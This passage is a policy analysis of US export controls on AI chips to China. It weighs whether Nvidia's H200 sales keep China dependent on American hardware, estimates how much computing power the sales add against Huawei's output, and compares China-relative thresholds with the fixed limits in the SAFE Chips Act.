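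The Biden administration planned a quota measured in TPP. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which assigned total amounts of computing power to individual countries. BIS also set up a dashboard for these allocations. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so BIS has a model for tracking a quota but no experience of running one.

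Whatever method BIS chose, it would need to set an expiry date for unused licenses. Beijing can hold up imports after Washington has approved them, as it did with the H200. Without a deadline, Nvidia could hold most of the quota for chips that never enter China, while AMD has a willing buyer but no license.

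## Would such sales keep China dependent on US chips?

Moolenaar's first aim for the rolling threshold was to keep China dependent on American hardware. Many people give the same reason for letting Nvidia sell far better chips than he would allow. One of the bills before Congress would require an official finding on whether they are right.

### The argument for selling

Supporters argue that Chinese AI companies prefer American chips because the chips are better. If so, whenever these companies buy a chip from Nvidia, Huawei loses a sale and a user who might have helped it find faults. Developers who stay on Nvidia's chips keep writing software for them, which makes switching harder. The profits also pay for research that keeps American chips ahead.

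ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes all of these points in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. It welcomed the H200 decision because exports would "divert funds from Chinese competitors to U.S. companies." It objected only to the government's 25 percent charge, which makes the American chip a worse deal.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that Huawei will invest more if American chips are harder for China to get, because a shortage gives it a bigger market. It recommends selling China "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips.

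Trump administration officials have made similar arguments. Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips. Lutnick went further in his July 2025 CNBC interview, saying the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get addicted to American technology.

Jensen Huang defended sales to China for years as Nvidia's chief executive. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He was more guarded in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He still wanted the world to build its AI on American technology, but he wrote that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and he did not ask for permission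 to sell to China. He admitted that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. He signed the testimony as chief executive, although Reuters had reported his resignation in November.

### Nvidia's sales in China

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. That October he said it had reached zero.

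Nvidia's revenue from China held up for longer. According to its annual reports, China and Hong Kong provided about $7 billion, or 26 percent of its revenue, in the year ending January 2022, the last full year before the controls. Three years later the share had halved to 13 percent, but the amount had grown to $17 billion. Nvidia was selling China weaker chips that the controls allowed, while its sales elsewhere grew much faster. These totals also include other products, such as graphics cards for games.

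The United States interrupted that business in April 2025 by requiring a license for the H20, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss. Washington let sales resume that summer, but at the end of July Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied. ITIF writes that in September the Chinese government decided to ban its companies from buying Nvidia products.

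H200 sales also began badly. Early in 2026, according to Geopolitical Monitor, Chinese buyers put off ordering until they knew the US conditions and how likely they were to get approval. Sales became substantial only in the quarter ending October 25, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. In the year ending January 2025, Nvidia's sales to China had averaged more than $4 billion a quarter.

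Nobody seems to have published Nvidia's market share for that quarter, but it can be estimated roughly. If an H200 costs about $25,000, Nvidia sold roughly 100,000 of them. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips for 2026 works out to 375,000 per quarter. On those figures, Nvidia supplied about a fifth of the two companies' chips and just under a third of their combined TPP. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and those made by Huawei's Chinese rivals.

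Nvidia's licensed chip shipments to China lasted only one quarter. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company had stopped the shipments and had no current plans to resume them. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data center revenue from China (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

Nvidia's halt is weak evidence about what Beijing would accept in future, because Kress gave no reason for it. Beijing was holding back large imports at the time, so opponents of chip sales could cite the halt as proof that Beijing no longer wants American chips. But Nvidia was also becoming more cautious. On the day of Kress's statement, it announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a Chinese business report, describes the new management as markedly more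 careful about China than Huang was. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The evidence about Chinese companies is much clearer. They reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, and they have paid smugglers for hundreds of thousands of other Nvidia chips. So the first part of the argument is right about the buyers, but they need their government's permission to buy the chips.

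ITIF acknowledges that Beijing would rather have Chinese companies use domestic chips, even inferior ones, and concludes that the American ban on the H20 was advancing Beijing's goal. That may be true, but lifting the ban does not bring the customers back if Beijing then imposes its own.

### What CUDA does

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and the framework runs each step using a kernel. A kernel is a small program that does one job on the chip, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Nvidia and many outside programmers have spent years writing and tuning kernels for Nvidia's chips.

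Huawei's equivalent is CANN, and its native framework is Huawei's MindSpore. To move a model from Nvidia to Ascend chips, a company has to find or write a replacement for each kernel the model uses, then check that the results are still correct and the model runs fast enough. Yu, for example, made twelve changes to the source code just to get two models running.

ITIF warns that developers who have gone to the trouble of switching to Huawei's chips may not want to switch back. If ITIF is right, the difficulty of switching that now keeps companies with Nvidia will later keep them with Huawei. Selling US chips to China would then do much more to keep it dependent on them before the big developers switch than afterward.

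Switching chips is also getting easier. A programmer can write a kernel in a language such as TileLang, and a compiler then translates it into instructions for a particular chip. DeepSeek says TileLang offers "a simpler programming model" than CUDA, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). A company whose kernels are in TileLang has less to rewrite when it changes chips, though it usually still has to tune them for the new chip to get its full speed.

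### DeepSeek between Nvidia and Huawei

DeepSeek shows how quickly a company can switch chip suppliers. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use Huawei's chips after the success of its R1 model that January. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but failed, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

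On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek announced that it had developed programming tools with Huawei and made them public. The two companies had also worked jointly on a system of 128 linked Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its own software, including its libraries for matrix multiplication and communication between chips.

Two months later, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers on Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial traffic. Over two hours, half of all requests got the first piece of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the rest of each answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second. The requests were long, averaging about 98,000 tokens.

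These figures come from DeepSeek and somewhat overstate the chip's performance, because the system had already processed most of that input for earlier requests and could reuse the work. DeepSeek gave no comparable figures for Nvidia's chips. Still, customers were using the service, which is better evidence than a laboratory test that a Chinese developer can run inference without Nvidia's chips.

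Running Huawei's Ascend chips also seems profitable. CFi.CN's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a short digest of Chinese brokers' research, puts the revenue from each chip at 117.9 yuan, or about $18, per hour. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it would earn back its price in about seven weeks of full use, not counting electricity and other equipment. The digest does not explain how the figure was calculated, so the actual payback could take much longer.

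DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek can use whichever chips it can get. The brokers expect Chinese developers to run finished models on Ascend chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. If that happens, China will still depend on Nvidia for training, but the H200s it imports will supplement Huawei's chips, not replace them.

Even China's dependence on US chips for training may not last. Huawei expects developers to use its systems widely for training in 2027. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report based partly on tests of a 950PR, predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027. It describes Huawei's software as mature, which is hard to reconcile with Yu's experience on older Ascend chips. The difference may be partly because DeepSeek has engineers who can fix problems that an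 ordinary customer cannot.

Other companies can now use those fixes for free. Chu (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that DeepSeek wanted to help more teams use Chinese chips. The brokers expect the developers of Qwen and GLM, two other leading Chinese models, to adapt to Ascend faster as a result.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek would have done all this if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted. Shan and Patel describe a trade between DeepSeek, which could not buy the computing power it needed, and Huawei, which had no leading AI developer to prove its chips. That supports Brookings' claim that a shortage of American chips drives Chinese companies toward Huawei. But Shan and Patel also mention pressure from inside and outside China to build everything at home, and more H200s would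 not remove the pressure from inside.

DeepSeek and Huawei announced their tools in the same quarter that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips to China, which offers little support for the argument that sales keep China dependent. But work on the tools must have begun earlier, and DeepSeek may not have been among the buyers, so this is a poor test of what a large, steady supply would do.

### Whether Huawei loses the sale

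Nvidia's sales to China would reduce Huawei's only if the two companies together could supply more chips than Chinese companies want. Suppose Chinese companies want 4 million AI chips in a year and Huawei can make 1.5 million. If Nvidia sells them 2 million, Huawei can still sell every chip it makes, and Chinese companies are still 500,000 short. Huawei would lose sales only if Nvidia sold more than 2.5 million.

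Huawei was in roughly this position in 2026, with its 910C sold out and customers waiting more than a year for its newest chips. US chip sales could still have cost it some money, because buyers with an alternative will not pay as much. They could also have made Huawei's suppliers less willing to build factories for future demand. But Huawei could not have used more money to buy the foreign memory and chipmaking machines it lacked.

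ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* also favors strict controls on chipmaking machines, especially the most advanced lithography, because they slow the whole Chinese industry and it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish." If those controls are what holds Huawei back, selling China more US chips will not slow Huawei much further.

Huawei's chip shortage also limits how many developers use its Ascend chips. These developers find faults and write software that helps later developers. Huawei already has more customers, including DeepSeek, than it can supply, so losing some developers to Nvidia would matter little.

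If Huawei's output ever catches up with demand, each American chip sold in China will displace a Chinese one, as supporters of the sales want. But by then Beijing will have much less reason to let American chips in.

### Whether Nvidia needs the money

Chip research is expensive, as supporters say. Nvidia spent more than $12 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Mario Ottero of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity in the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026). Ottero argues that American chipmakers cannot pay for such research from domestic sales alone, since about two-thirds of the revenue of six leading companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, comes from abroad.

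That figure covers every foreign market, though, and export limits on China do not stop Nvidia from selling to Japan or France. The licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October 2026. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75 percent, those sales brought in about $1.8 billion after production costs.

Nvidia's operating expenses for the quarter, which include research, were $9.2 billion, so the profit from China would have covered about a fifth of them. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. Without any sales to China, it could have kept its research budget by cutting those payments by about 6 percent.

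In late 2026, research funding was a weak reason for Nvidia to sell to China. It was a stronger reason in 2025, when the company's $5.5 billion loss on the H20 was nearly as large as its operating expenses for the quarter that ended that October. It may also be a stronger reason for smaller companies, or if Nvidia's other customers cut back on AI spending.

### Whether a small margin is enough

Most supporters of the dependence argument have in mind a much better chip than Moolenaar would allow. Brookings wanted to sell highly capable chips, and ITIF defended sales of the H200, whose lead over the 910C is about three times what the SCALE Act would allow.

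Beijing's treatment of the H20 and the H200 suggests that the size of a US chip's advantage affects whether China will import it. The H20 had faster memory than Huawei's 910C but only a fifth of its TPP, and China banned it. The H200 was better on both measures, and China held back large imports but let some in. A chip 10 percent better than the 910C would fall between the H20 and the H200. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since Huawei's shortage may have worsened in the year between them.

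Writing about the world market, Brookings argues that America's best chips need to be clearly ahead of Huawei's. If they were only slightly better, it says, many countries would have a strong incentive to build entire AI systems from Huawei's products, because they already use so many of its phones and other devices. Huawei is even stronger inside China, so by this reasoning a 10 percent advantage would do little to keep Chinese customers.

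A small lead per chip can also disappear in a large system. ITIF points out that Huawei competes by selling whole systems of linked chips. A customer choosing between two systems may not care that each American chip is 10% faster, particularly if Huawei's system comes with more chips and engineers to install it.

Buyers also have to consider the risk that either government cuts off the supply. Suppose a company sees a 25 percent chance of a cutoff over the life of its chips, and expects that moving its software to Huawei afterward would cost 30 percent of what it paid for the chips. The expected loss is 0.25 × 30 percent, or 7.5 percent of the chips' price. That cancels three-quarters of a 10 percent advantage, even if Nvidia charges nothing extra.

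Nvidia's CUDA software does give Chinese companies a reason to keep using American chips. Huawei's chips seem to reach a smaller share of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's do, so an American chip with a 10 percent advantage on paper might be almost 40 percent better in use. That could be enough to persuade a company to buy the American chip if it needs to train a model now and cannot spare engineers to rewrite its software. But each improvement in Huawei's software reduces this extra advantage, and under a China-relative limit Nvidia could not make up for the loss by selling a faster chip.

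With a rolling threshold, Chinese companies would also know in advance how much they could gain by waiting for American chips. A developer might now hope that Washington will one day permit a Blackwell chip several times faster than anything Huawei makes, but under the SCALE Act the best legal American chip would stay within 10 percent of the performance of a chip Huawei already makes in volume. The developer could then invest in software for Huawei's Ascend chips with little risk, because choosing Huawei would never leave it far behind.

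None of this matters much during a shortage, when companies will buy almost any useful chip they can import.

### Did American controls cause Beijing's distrust?

Supporters of sales argue that Beijing turns American chips away because Washington has changed the rules so often. Geopolitical Monitor calls the January 2026 policy "permission without predictability" and argues that China cannot reliably build on American technology, even when it can buy the chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes recent American policy as inconsistent and says that even friendly countries must be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control.

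Huawei's history offers some support for the claim that sales would keep China dependent. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in Taiwan in 2019, according to ITIF, and Huawei moved production to mainland China after the United States restricted it. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials found Lutnick's comments about addiction insulting, and that regulators then began discouraging companies from buying the H20.

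But China wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Its government set up a 139 billion yuan fund for the chip industry in 2014, and *Made in China 2025*, a 2015 industrial plan, set targets for self-reliance in semiconductors and other technologies. CXMT, which may now supply memory for Huawei's chips, was founded in 2017 with 24 billion yuan. ITIF cites an estimate by the historian Chris Miller that in almost every year since 2014, China has probably spent as much on chips as the United States did through the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking.

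The later funds were larger. China put 204 billion yuan into the second in 2019 and 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) into the third in 2024. American restrictions may explain part of the increase, but the industry was also growing, and the government may have expanded the funds because it was satisfied with the first.

The history of Nvidia's market share suggests that China's subsidies and its customers' choices had different causes. China had been subsidizing its chip industry for years when Nvidia still had 95 percent of the market, by Huang's account. Chinese companies seriously considered domestic chips only after US controls made Nvidia's chips worse and harder to get. Huawei's chips also improved over those years, so the controls were not the only cause of the change, but this history is still the supporters' best evidence.

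Reopening the market would probably affect companies more than the government. ByteDance or Alibaba might delay moving their software to Ascend if they could count on getting Nvidia's chips, but Beijing was already spending heavily on chips when Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best. ITIF itself says that China aims to replace imports in products as different as mobile phones and older types of chips, most of which US AI chip controls do not cover. Renewed H200 sales are therefore unlikely to end China's effort to make its own AI chips.

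A long period of steady American supply would best test the two explanations. If Beijing restricts American chips mainly because it distrusts the supply, it would gradually relax its restrictions as American policy became more reliable. If it mainly wants to build up Huawei, it would let in American chips during a shortage and restrict them again as Huawei's output grew, whatever Washington did. Events in 2026 fit the second explanation somewhat better, since Beijing let in a limited number of H200s while Huawei was sold out and held back the rest after Washington had approved ten buyers. But a government that distrusted its supplier might do the same, and China has not had two years of stable American rules since 2022.

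A China-relative limit could provide some of that stability, because Nvidia and its customers would know the formula in advance. But the SCALE Act would provide little of it, because BIS could still refuse any sale. A Chinese company planning a data center for the next four years could not count on buying a second batch of chips.

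## How much computing power would such sales add in China?

Critics of chip sales care more about how many chips China has than about who makes them. They argue that China's chips fall short in both quantity and quality, so even an American chip no better than Huawei's would add to China's total computing power. On ChinaTalk, McGuire called that total "a function of quality times quantity".

Jeff Smith and Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, make the same case in *Supercharging China's AI capabilities would be a mistake* (Washington Examiner, 2025). They write that no Chinese chipmaker can yet meet the demand, so more American chips would simply help Chinese companies build better AI models.

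Both sides need to know how many of the imported chips would replace Chinese ones. An American chip that replaces one of Huawei's hurts Huawei and leaves China with about as much computing power as before. If Huawei has no chip to sell, the American chip does it little harm and adds all of its computing power to China's total. So the more that sales hold Huawei back, the less computing power they add in China.

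### The sum for 500,000 chips

If the American and Chinese chips are equally good, the sum is:

net gain = imports × (1 − share that replaces Chinese chips)

A US chip sold to China replaces a Chinese chip only if the Chinese chip is never made as a result. If Huawei loses a sale to Nvidia but sells the same chip to someone else, China's total still rises by one chip.

Suppose American companies sell China 500,000 chips that match the 910C, with a TPP of 12,000 each.

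| Share that replaces Chinese chips | Chinese chips never made | Net gain in chips | Net gain in H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500,000 | 380,000 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 250,000 | 190,000 |
| 100% | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

With no replacement, the gain would exceed the computing power of xAI's Colossus. In December 2025, McGuire described Colossus as the largest AI data center in operation, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

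An imported chip that outperforms the Chinese chip it replaces still adds computing power. If the 500,000 imports were each 10 percent more powerful than a 910C and each replaced one, they would add as much computing power as 50,000 910Cs. If Nvidia's chips reach more of their theoretical speed than the 910C does, as DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found, 500,000 imports with the same TPP as the 910C could add the equivalent of about 135,000 910Cs.

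### Why the share is near zero

Huawei still could not meet Chinese demand in late 2026, so any Huawei chip that one buyer passed up would go to another. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, had urged suppliers to work faster and make more.

Huawei benefits from making demand look strong, but prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). Cambricon and two smaller rivals also raised their quotes. Higher memory prices explain much of the increase, and buyers may have negotiated lower prices. But resellers, who don't pay for memory, were at one point charging over 30 percent extra for the 910C, according to the Chinese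 technology commentary *有钱也买不到？* (佳明, 2026).

Large buyers were also turning to smaller suppliers. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese chip designer, had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, including some it had meant to use itself.

Beijing's import rules probably keep the share low as well. In July it planned to let selected companies buy a limited number of H200s, but they would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*

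ITIF argued the opposite in December 2025, saying China did not need the H200 because it already had about a quarter of the world's computing capacity and a surplus after a boom in data center construction. If that were still true, some imported chips might sit idle. But a country can have empty data centers and still lack good chips, and a surplus of AI chips seems unlikely when the 910C has sold out.

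### The 250 percent estimate

The best-known estimate comes from McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2026. He calculated that a million H200s would raise the AI computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. He wrote that adding a million H100s would double the increase.

His figure implies that China would make the equivalent of only 400,000 H200s in 2026. It also assumes that all the imports arrive within the year and replace no Chinese chips. The comparison excludes smuggled and rented chips.

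Two think tanks reached similar results. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the Center for a New American Security averaged two forecasts of Chinese production in 2026: 300,000 910Cs from SemiAnalysis, and 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 910Ds from Bloomberg. Converted by TPP, the average equals about 390,000 H200s. The January rule would allow imports equal to 890,000 H200s, an increase of about 230 percent.

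*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used the same import figure and put the increase at over 250 percent. Its agreement with the other two estimates adds little confidence, because all three rely on low figures for Chinese production.

McGuire had used higher production figures himself a month earlier. In the median case of his December study, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s. Together they have about as much computing power as 630,000 H200s, so importing a million H200s would add 158 percent to that total.

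The next table repeats the calculation with several production estimates, assuming that imports replace no Chinese chips. Huawei's target of 2 million chips is the upper end of the range 佳明 reports, and the calculation for it assumes the same mix of models as Epoch AI's estimate.

| Estimate of Chinese production in 2026 | H200-equivalents | Gain from 1 million H200s | Gain from 1 million chips equal to the 910C | Gain from 500,000 chips equal to the 910C |
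|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 390,000 | 256% | 195% | 97% |
| McGuire, January (implied) | 400,000 | 250% | 190% | 95% |
| McGuire, December, median case | 630,000 | 158% | 120% | 60% |
| Epoch AI | 870,000 | 115% | 87% | 44% |
| Huawei's upper target | 1,160,000 | 86% | 66% | 33% |
| McGuire, December, high case | 1,270,000 | 79% | 60% | 30% |

Limiting American chips to the 910C's level reduces the gain in computing power by about a quarter, whichever production estimate is right. The number of chips sold matters much more. Half a million H200s would add less computing power than a million chips that only match the 910C.

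Epoch AI's production estimate is the most detailed, but it may be too high for 2026. According to Huxiu, Eric Xu said in the autumn that few 950PRs had reached the market and that systems using the 950DT would not be supplied in volume until around the end of the year. If no 950DTs count toward 2026 production, a million H200s would add 142 percent.

Huawei's revenue forecast also suggests lower output. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Selling the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in $6.7 billion at the price early in the year, about 60,000 yuan each. Selling its 320,000 950DTs would bring in another $6.4 billion at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. Those two models would exceed Huawei's forecast even without any 910C sales. However, the forecast may be out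 of date, and large customers may get discounts.

Epoch AI's total, however, covers only Huawei. If Cambricon met its target of 500,000 chips and they were as fast as Huawei's 950s, the gain from a million H200s would fall to 89 percent. A reasonable range for 2026 is therefore about 90 to 160 percent, which is well below McGuire's 250 percent but still roughly a doubling.

All these percentages compare imports with one year's production. A million H200s would increase the total computing power of the chips China already had at the end of 2025 by about half, and half a million chips equal to the 910C would increase it by about a fifth.

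Actual sales have been much smaller. The roughly 100,000 H200s that Nvidia sold in the quarter ending in October would add about 12 percent to Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

### Memory changes the answer

The gain can be very different when measured in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference. Epoch AI's mix of Huawei chips for 2026 has a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 billion GB/s. Half a million Nvidia H20s would raise that by about 52 percent but add only 9 percent to the combined TPP.

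A million H200s would add about 124 percent to the bandwidth and 115 percent to the TPP. IAPS is right that the boost to inference would be larger, but the difference is small by these figures.

### What China would do with the chips

Chinese companies would probably use many of the chips for training. According to McGuire, the computing power needed to train a leading AI model has grown an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. The Washington Examiner quoted its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

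Beijing's behavior supports this. Analysts told Feng that it was probably letting in some H200s to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. If Chinese developers still find it hard to train on Ascend chips, the percentages above understate how much these sales would add to China's training capacity, because much of Huawei's output does not help with training.

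In McGuire's larger scenario, Nvidia sells three million H200s in 2026, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, getting 750,000 each. Any of the four could then build a data center almost three times as powerful as Colossus was in late 2025. But three million chips is about three times what the January rule appears to allow.

Chips also run trained models for users, which is called inference. IAPS estimates that DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million people a month with 100,000 H200s, or about 8,000 people per chip. If memory bandwidth sets the limit, 500,000 chips equal to the 910C could serve about 2.7 billion, nearly twice China's population. China probably needs more chips for inference than these figures suggest, because people who chat with a model now and then use very little computing power. The requests DeepSeek handles on its Ascend chips are far longer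 than a typical chat message, and companies that want AI agents to work for hours will need many more chips per user.

The evidence about research is thinner. Researchers need chips to test new methods before a full training run, so a company with few to spare can test fewer of them. Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, told a conference in Beijing that American computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours," according to the advocacy group FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Most of that range, 10 to 100 times, is above the national estimates, so he may have been comparing individual companies.

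Eric Xu suggested that American developers, with their "massive computing power," might see risks in their models that Chinese developers cannot yet see, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). Huawei sells computing equipment, so Xu has reason to say that Chinese companies need more of it. In January, CNAS wrote that Chinese officials were reportedly discussing whether to exempt research and universities from their informal restrictions on the H200.

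China's military buys AI from ordinary companies. In a study cited by CNAS, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations that had won more than one AI-related military contract were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. IAPS says researchers have found dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and that procurement records show interest in battlefield decisions, surveillance and deepfakes for psychological operations.

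These records show that the military wants the software, but not how many chips it needs. Running a finished model for a few thousand officers takes few chips, and the Chinese government could reserve Huawei chips for that even during a shortage. The military would probably gain more from better commercial models, which it could use without having any imported chips itself. A license condition that bars military buyers would do little to prevent that.

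### If Huawei makes millions of chips

In a report presented to the US government, Nvidia warned, without giving dates, that "Huawei production and sales will soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China, according to The Wire China.

Higher output would make the imports a smaller part of China's supply, though they would still give China 500,000 more chips. If Huawei made four million 950s in 2027, the most aggressive of McGuire's assumptions, 500,000 imported chips equal to the 910C would add 19 percent to that year's production. By Epoch AI's figures, they would add 44 percent in 2026.

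The net gain would shrink only once supply caught up with demand. Suppose Chinese companies want 4.2 million chips in 2027, Huawei can make 4 million, and American companies sell 500,000. Supply would exceed demand by 300,000. If Huawei cut its production by that amount, the replacement share would be 60 percent and the net gain would be 200,000 chips.

McGuire accepts part of this reply. He told ChinaTalk that what American companies should export would be "a different conversation" if China could meet its own demand with its own chips. He does not expect that soon, because he thinks demand is growing faster than Chinese production. Prices and waiting times in late 2026 suggest he was right about that year. They are weaker evidence about 2028, when Huawei could have better chips and more Chinese-made memory.

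### Chips abroad

Another reply is that Chinese companies can already rent American chips in other countries. In February 2026, Tang and Tran called this "a path of least resistance" around the controls. FDD Action says DeepSeek has relied partly on rented foreign chips for its leading models.

A company that buys a chip to replace a rented one gains little computing power. If 100,000 of the 500,000 imported chips replaced rented chips of equal performance, the computing power available to Chinese companies would rise by the equivalent of 400,000 chips, while the number of chips inside China would rise by 500,000.

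During a shortage, though, most companies would probably buy the new chips and keep renting. BIS's November 2026 rule also makes large overseas rentals harder, so Chinese companies now have fewer rented chips to give up. A chip inside China is more useful for military and other sensitive work than one a foreign owner can switch off.

McGuire raises the possibility that Chinese companies with enough American chips at home could send Huawei's chips to data centers abroad. The net gain inside China would then be smaller, but Chinese companies would control just as many chips. Huawei has put off selling its chips abroad, so this is unlikely to happen on a large scale for now.

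### Doing more with each chip

Chinese developers have learned to get more out of scarce chips. Patel and colleagues mention two methods, large batches and disaggregated serving. With large batches, a chip reads a model's weights from memory once and uses them to answer many users at the same time. With disaggregated serving, some chips process the users' questions and others generate the answers, so each step can run on hardware that suits it.

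More efficient methods make every chip more valuable, including imported ones. If a new method doubled the number of users each chip could serve, 500,000 imported chips would do the work of a million under the old method. The imports would matter less only if Chinese companies had a fixed amount of work to do and had nearly finished it. DeepSeek, which is known for efficient methods, still says it lacks computing power, so such methods hardly reduce the importance of imports.

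### Fewer Chinese chips later

Imports could also reduce China's future production. If Huawei earned less in 2026, it might build less capacity for 2028, and the gain from the imports would partly disappear. Over several years, the sum becomes:

net gain = imports − Chinese chips never made, now or later

If Huawei would otherwise make the equivalent of three million 910Cs over the next two years, its output would have to fall by a sixth to cancel the gain from 500,000 imports. A 5 percent fall would reduce that output by 150,000 chips, leaving China with a net gain of 350,000.

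A fall of one-sixth looks unlikely while memory and manufacturing capacity limit Huawei more than money does. If imports forced Huawei to cut its prices by 10 percent, it would lose about $1.2 billion of its expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue. The government could easily replace that amount from its third chip fund.

The effect could be larger after 2028 if Chinese factories can then use extra money to make more chips. By then, chips imported in 2026 would already have been training and running Chinese models for two years.

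## What the bills in Congress use instead

The SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which have more support than Moolenaar's SCALE Act, would write into law fixed limits that don't rise automatically when Chinese chips improve. Both bills would also require officials to tell Congress how certain decisions would affect America's lead over China in computing power.

### The SAFE Chips Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in December 2025. The bill would ban sales to China of any data center chip that reaches one of the limits below. The table compares them with Nvidia's H20.

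| Measure | Ban starts at | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,800 | 2,370 |
| TPP, if density is at least 1.6 | 2,400 | 2,370 |
| Density, if TPP is at least 1,600 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,100 | 4,000 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,100 | 900 |
| Memory plus interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 5,000 | 4,900 |

The H20 is below every limit, three of them by less than 3 percent, so the sponsors almost certainly meant to leave it out of the ban. BIS could still require a license to export the chip, as it did in April 2025.

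For most chips, the effective TPP limit is 2,400 rather than 4,800. A chip between the two is allowed only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, nearly twice as much as the H20 has. The 2,400 limit is 80 percent below the TPP of Huawei's 910C and 70 percent below the announced TPP of its 950 chips. The memory limit, though, is 28 percent above the 910C's bandwidth and slightly above the 950DT's, so Nvidia could still sell China competitive chips for inference.

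Commerce could not change these numbers for 30 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the numbers would stay in place until June 2029. By then Huawei plans to be selling the 970, whose TPP would be about 13 times the practical limit. After the freeze, any change would need a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, the group of agencies that decides which foreign companies go on the trade blacklist.

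Chinese capability would become a factor only when the commerce secretary plans a change. At least 30 days before publishing the change, the secretary would have to brief two congressional committees on what the resulting sales would do for leading Chinese AI companies and for China's military. The briefing would also have to analyze "how and to what extent" the United States would keep its advantage in computing.

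The bill sets no minimum for that advantage. The secretary could tell the committees that the American lead would fall from 10:1 to 7:1 and, with the agencies' votes, raise the limit anyway. The briefing also does not have to cover the performance of China's own chips, on which a China-relative limit depends.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

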